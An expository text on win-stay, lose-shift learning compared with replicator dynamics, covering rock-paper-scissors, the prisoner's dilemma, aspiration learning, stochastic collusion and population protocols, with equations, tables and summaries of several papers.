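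Robbins's two slot machines, which pay out with chances 0.8 and 0.4, have loss rates of 0.2 and 0.6. The lose-shift equation settles at x = 0.6/0.8 = 3/4, the long-run share of tries that Robbins's gambler gives to the better machine. The replicator equation, dx/dt = 0.4x(1 − x), would take x to 1. Lose-shift keeps x below 1 because even the better machine sometimes fails, and the agent then switches to the other one.

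To see when the two equations agree in a game, let L_lm be 1 if action l loses against action m and 0 otherwise. Substituting c₁ = L₁₁x + L₁₂(1 − x) and c₂ = L₂₁x + L₂₂(1 − x) gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(L₂₁ − L₁₂) + (1 − x)²L₂₂ − x²L₁₁.

The first term alone gives a replicator equation. The other two terms vanish only if players who choose the same action never both lose. This condition holds in the two-action game if players keep their action after a draw, and the equation is then dx/dt = x(1 − x). The condition fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where two defectors both count as losing.

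### Where losers go in rock-paper-scissors

With three actions, "change" leaves a loser two choices. Suppose agents switch outright after a loss and stay after a win or a draw. If losers adopt the action that beat them, every match between l and m adds one player to the winning action, and

dx_l/dt = x_l (Hx)_l.

This is exactly the replicator equation for the sign matrix, and the population circles the equilibrium.

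Now let losers choose either of the other two actions with equal probability. Rock players lose to paper at rate x_rock x_paper, and half of the losers from each of the other actions move to rock, so

dx_rock/dt = −x_rock x_paper + ½x_paper x_scissors + ½x_scissors x_rock.

Each share differs from 1/3 by a small displacement e. Since the three displacements sum to zero, the linearised equation for rock reduces to de_rock/dt = ½e_scissors, and similarly de_paper/dt = ½e_rock and de_scissors/dt = ½e_paper. The eigenvalues are −1/4 ± i√3/4, and their negative real part makes the population spiral into the equilibrium.

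A loser could also pick the action that would have beaten its opponent. For example, a rock player who loses to paper would switch to scissors. This rule damps the cycles even more strongly.

| A loser switches to | Eigenvalues at the centre | Distance left after one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The action that beat it | ±i/√3 | 100% |
| Either other action, at random | −1/4 ± i√3/4 | 2.7% |
| The action that beats its opponent's | −1/2 ± i√3/6 | 0.002% |

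If a fraction r of losers copy the winner and the rest take the third action, the real part of the eigenvalues is −(1 − r)/2. The cycles therefore persist only if every loser copies. Even if one loser in ten takes the third action, each circuit reduces the distance from the equilibrium to about 56% of its previous value.

The two non-copying rules can also introduce actions that no agent is playing. If half the agents play rock and half play paper, random switching adds scissors players at a rate of 1/8. Under the replicator equation, the share playing scissors would stay at zero.

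### The prisoner's dilemma

With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and an aspiration level between 1 and 3, a player wins exactly when its opponent cooperates. Two fixed partners who follow strict Pavlov therefore reach mutual cooperation within two rounds from any starting point. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator loses and switches, so both defect in the next round. Both then lose and switch to cooperation, where they stay.

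Random matching breaks the coordination. Let x be the share of cooperators. Cooperators and defectors both lose at rate 1 − x, the chance of meeting a defector, so

dx/dt = (1 − x)² − x(1 − x) = (1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The share of cooperators, x, settles at one half from any start below 1. Two defectors who meet still switch to cooperation together, but their next opponents may be defectors. Full cooperation is also a rest point, but it is unstable because a single defector turns its opponents into defectors. The replicator equation for the one-shot game instead leads to full defection. Random switchers earn 2.25 on average at x = 1/2, while players in a population of defectors earn 1.

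These results depend on the aspiration level. The table gives the outcome of outright switching for other levels.

| Aspiration level | Two fixed partners | Random matching | Cooperation settles at | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Stay as they are, except that a lone cooperator gives up | dx/dt = −x(1 − x) | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation within two rounds | dx/dt = (1 − x)(1 − 2x) | 1/2 | 2.25 |
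| Between 3 and 5 | Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | dx/dt = (1 − x)² − x | 0.38 | 2 |
| Above 5 | Both switch every round | dx/dt = 1 − 2x | 1/2 | 2.25 |

Agents with low aspirations accept mutual defection, and the equation is a replicator equation only in that case. Agents who aspire to a payoff above 3 are dissatisfied with mutual cooperation, so they cannot sustain it even with a fixed partner.

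An all-or-nothing threshold also discards information about the size of payoffs. At x = 1/2, defectors earn 3 on average and cooperators 1.5, but both lose half their matches. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* analyses agents whose chance of switching depends only slightly on their payoff. Such agents favour the risk-dominant action, the one that earns more against an opponent who plays both actions equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma that is defection, so cooperation would settle slightly below one half. The result holds on any network and for any mixture of personal aspiration levels, except that cooperation can become the more common action if agents aspire to more when they defect than when they cooperate.

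In a finite population, the equation for random matching eventually fails. *Playing With Population Protocols* (2009) points out that Pavlov players reach full cooperation with probability 1 and that it is the only state they can never leave. Starting from universal defection, four agents need 17 random matches on average to reach it, and ten need about 518. In larger populations, each additional agent multiplies the time by about 1.5, so a hundred agents would need more than 10¹⁸ matches. In practice, a large population stays near the point where half the players cooperate.

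The pattern of matches can also determine how quickly cooperation spreads. Dyer and Mohanaraj place n players on a ring and modify Pavlov to make it harder to exploit. A permanent defector makes an ordinary Pavlov player alternate between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, while Pavlov averages 0.5. The modified strategy has a parameter for how forgiving players are. Dyer and Mohanaraj prove that with enough forgiveness the ring converges in a time of order n log n, slightly more than proportional to its size. With too little, the time grows exponentially, and their simulations suggest a sharp transition.

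### Cooperation by a chance run

Two fixed partners who learn gradually lose the advantage of switching together. If they cooperate with probabilities p and q, linear reward-penalty learning gives

dp/dτ = (1 − q)(1 − 2p),  dq/dτ = (1 − p)(1 − 2q),

which leads to one half for both, as under random matching. But the equations describe average changes, and a lucky run can take two real learners to full cooperation.

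Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied this in 2002 with a model that also accounts for the size of a win or loss. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicates and analyses the model. In the version that Macy and Flache studied most, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the aspiration level is fixed at 2. Subtracting 2 from each payoff and dividing by the largest distance of any payoff from 2 gives a stimulus s of 1, 1/2, −1/2 or −1 respectively. With learning rate l, a positive stimulus moves the probability of the action just played a fraction ls of the way to 1. A negative stimulus reduces that probability by a fraction l|s|.

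Two players who start with the same probability p of cooperating always keep equal probabilities. For example, if one defects and the other cooperates, the rewarded defector and the disappointed cooperator both multiply p by 1 − l. The four possible outcomes change p as follows.

| Outcome | Chance | Change in both players' p |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | p² | l(1 − p)/2 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 2p(1 − p) | −lp |
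| Both defect | (1 − p)² | l(1 − p)/2 |

The expected change is l(1 − p)(1/2 − p − p²). It is zero at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37, and every path of the differential equation that starts below p = 1 leads there. Macy and Flache call this point a self-correcting equilibrium. Mutual cooperation at p = 1 is a self-reinforcing equilibrium, because both players are satisfied.

Near p = 1, p is most likely to rise, but on average it falls. When l = 0.5 and p = 0.9, both players cooperate with probability 0.81, which raises p to 0.925, but if one of them defects, p falls to 0.45. The average change is a fall of about 0.06. Yet each joint success makes the next more likely, and two players at 0.9 have about a 44% chance of cooperating in every later round. Macy called this route to cooperation stochastic collusion. Izquierdo and colleagues report a proof that in this game the players' probabilities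 of cooperating converge to 1 with probability 1.

The time pairs take to settle into cooperation depends strongly on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of two rates, starting from p = 0.5. With l = 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, their probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. The chance that a pair at 0.37 immediately begins an unbroken run of cooperation is about 0.15% at the higher rate and about 10⁻²² at the lower one. The differential equation therefore describes slow learners well for a very long time, but it predicts the wrong final outcome.

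Macy and Flache reported that in some experiments every pair had locked into cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues found this puzzling, because under the model's rules p can approach 1 but never reach it. They suggest that rounding errors may have brought p to exactly 1.

Occasional mistakes keep pairs from staying in cooperation permanently, because one player eventually defects by accident. Izquierdo and colleagues gave each player a small probability of choosing the wrong action. At l = 0.5 and an error rate of one in a thousand, pairs repeatedly fell out of cooperation and soon returned. At l = 0.25, they usually took much longer to return. With mistakes, the long-run distribution no longer depends on where the players start, but it is still concentrated near cooperation if mistakes are rare enough.

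An aspiration level of 0.5 makes mutual defection satisfactory as well, so players can settle into either outcome. With l = 0.5, pairs that began at p = 0.9 ended in cooperation about 70% of the time and in defection about 30%. Even rare mistakes then favour defection, because one mistaken defection disturbs mutual cooperation, whereas one mistaken cooperation earns 0 and strengthens the habit of defecting.

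### Aspirations that adapt

A fixed aspiration level determines in advance which outcomes are good enough, but agents could instead learn this from experience. In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011), the level is an average of past payoffs that gradually gives less weight to older ones. A player whose payoff falls below this level experiments with a probability proportional to the shortfall.

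If two players defect for long enough, their aspirations fall towards their payoff of 1 and they stop being disappointed. Models of this kind therefore add occasional random changes, or trembles, to the aspiration level. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved that two fixed partners then end up cooperating most of the time in the prisoner's dilemma if aspirations adjust slowly and trembles are rare.

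Trembles can help two defectors reach mutual cooperation. Suppose one defector's aspiration rises above 1 and it tries cooperating. Its partner earns 5, which raises the partner's aspiration too. When the first player returns to defecting, both earn 1 and are dissatisfied. If they happen to switch together, they earn 3 each, which is enough for both to stay. Moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection is harder, because a player who defects disappoints a partner used to earning 3, and the partner's response soon disappoints the defector as well.

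The theorem of Karandikar and colleagues does not cover Macy and Flache's model. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that the theorem assumes inertia, a bias towards the most recent action, which Macy and Flache's players lack. Flache and Macy's *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange* (2006) reports that in their own model, partners can recover from a breakdown of cooperation even if their aspirations adapt to recent experience.

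In spatial models, dissatisfied players often copy a neighbour instead of just switching actions. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* finds almost complete cooperation under this rule at intermediate aspiration levels, even when the temptation to defect is high. If aspirations are too high, nearly everyone is always dissatisfied, so copying becomes unconditional and the advantage disappears. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) let the aspiration level respond to each player's payoff and find that the outcome still depends on the initial level.

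### Fixed and changing partners

Strict Pavlov players cooperate with a fixed partner but not in a large population with random matching. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found the reverse for a different kind of learner. Each of their players has an initial probability of cooperating and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A pair plays about 10,000 rounds on average. Each player then adjusts these probabilities slightly in the direction that would most increase its own payoff against that partner.

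McAvoy and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,000 such learners with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In fixed pairs, most learned to defect, and the average payoff ended slightly above 1. When the players drew a new partner from the whole population before every learning step, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the value for full cooperation. Groups of only a few players did not reliably reach that value. In the limit of an infinite population, each learner still needs only a finite number of steps.

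The two results are compatible because partners change at different rates. Pavlov players under random matching meet someone new after every round, so nobody experiences the consequences of their last move. McAvoy and colleagues' learners change partners only between learning steps. They stay together for thousands of rounds, long enough for one player's conditional response to affect the other's payoff.

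### Pavlovian populations as computers

Outright switching also interests computer scientists, because a population of simple agents that change state when they meet can carry out a computation. In a population protocol, each agent has one of finitely many states, and agents in the same state are indistinguishable. When two agents meet, a fixed rule determines their new states. The input is the number of agents that start in each state, and the protocol has computed a yes-or-no answer once all agents permanently agree on it. Strict Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma is a small example, with the rules CC → CC, CD → DD and DD → CC, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

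Bournez and colleagues ask how much agents can compute when their rules must come from a game. In their definition, an agent keeps its action if its payoff reaches a threshold and otherwise switches to a best response to its opponent's action. The two agents in a meeting may have different payoff matrices, and an agent may play several games at once, with a separate action in each.

They prove that such populations can compute exactly the same predicates as unrestricted population protocols, the semilinear ones. These predicates test whether a weighted count of the agents reaches some number or leaves a given remainder on division, or combine such tests using "and", "or" and "not". Examples are whether at least five agents started in state 1 and whether the number that did is even. The result guarantees a correct answer if no reachable configuration is avoided forever, but it does not bound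 the time needed. Symmetric games appear to be much weaker. Bournez and colleagues suspect that such games cannot even count to five or test whether a number is even.

They also give a simple test for whether a deterministic set of rules can come from a game. For each action of the opponent, all agents that change must change to the same action, and agents already playing that action must keep it. Copying the winner in rock-paper-scissors passes this test, but for a game with different payoffs, such as 1 for matching the opponent, 0 for winning and −1 for losing. The best response to rock is then rock, and with a threshold of 0, scissors players who lose to rock switch to it. With the usual payoffs, the best response to rock is paper, so they switch to paper instead, and this rule is the most strongly damped of the three.

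Strict Pavlov fails the test in the prisoner's dilemma because, against a defector, a cooperator switches to defection and a defector switches to cooperation, so neither action is stable. Under the definition as printed, a disappointed defector would keep defecting, since defection is the best response to defection. The theorem therefore applies to a version of win-stay, lose-shift in which losers do not always shift. Requiring disappointed agents to choose the best action other than the one they just played would restore the usual Pavlov rule.

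### Two uses of the replicator equation

A replicator equation for the prisoner's dilemma can describe either how one player's probability of cooperating changes or how the shares of strategies such as Pavlov and tit-for-tat change in a population.

In *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe extend the equation for one learner to players who remember previous rounds. A player has a separate list of action probabilities for each history it can remember, and each list follows its own replicator equation. After a given history, an action's probability grows if its future payoff is higher than the player's average, and it changes faster the more often that history occurs. They prove that slow learners follow the same path as players who adjust their probabilities by a weighted form of gradient ascent. In matching pennies,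 where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players without memory circle the equilibrium, while players who remember one round move away from it and spend longer and longer near the edge of the strategy space.

In the second use, the actions in the payoff matrix are complete plans for a repeated game. The table below gives the average payoff per round in a long prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pavlov and tit-for-tat both begin by cooperating.

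| Payoff to the row strategy | Pavlov | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If y is the share of Pavlov in a population that otherwise always defects, the replicator equation gives dy/dt = −½y(1 − y)², so Pavlov dies out. In the same setting, tit-for-tat with share z grows according to dz/dt = 2z²(1 − z) and takes over. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, a permanent defector earns 2.5 against Pavlov, and Pavlov takes over if its share starts above one half. These equations track the share of agents following each strategy, whereas (1 − x)(1 − 2x) describes how agents who all follow Pavlov change their actions.

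Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, apply the second use to relationships that can start again. Each agent's strategy is a fixed sequence of m actions, the last of which it repeats forever. Two partners follow their sequences until their actions differ, and then both go back to the beginning. Russell and colleagues interpret the replicator equation as imitation, in which an agent compares its average payoff with another's and may adopt the other's entire sequence.

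A stable cooperative sequence must begin with a "hazing period" of mutual defection, which lowers the payoff from betraying a partner and starting again. With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, one round of hazing is not enough for very patient players. An agent who defects in the second round of every relationship earns 1 and 5 in turn, an average of 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. With two rounds of hazing, an agent who defects in the third round earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33. A permanent defector playing against Pavlov also alternates between T and P, so the same comparison applies between the average of T and P and the reward R.

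For very patient players, sequences of length 7 have 17 pure equilibria, of which 16 are cooperative and one is permanent defection. A population's initial shares determine which equilibrium it reaches. For sequences of length 3, if players value each round at 0.9 times the one before, permanent defection wins only if its initial share is more than 1.42 times that of the sequence defect, defect, cooperate, which is true of about 41% of starting populations drawn uniformly from the simplex. Russell and colleagues prove that this fraction shrinks to zero as sequences get longer and players more patient.

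Populations that avoid permanent defection may still not reach the highest payoff. In simulations from 100,000 starting populations, sequences with longer hazing periods than necessary attracted more populations than the sequence with the highest payoff, because other sequences exploit an agent who starts cooperating early. Accidental restarts make cooperation harder because partners must repeat the hazing. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable only if the chance of an accidental restart in each round is below one half, regardless of how long the sequences are or how patient the players are.
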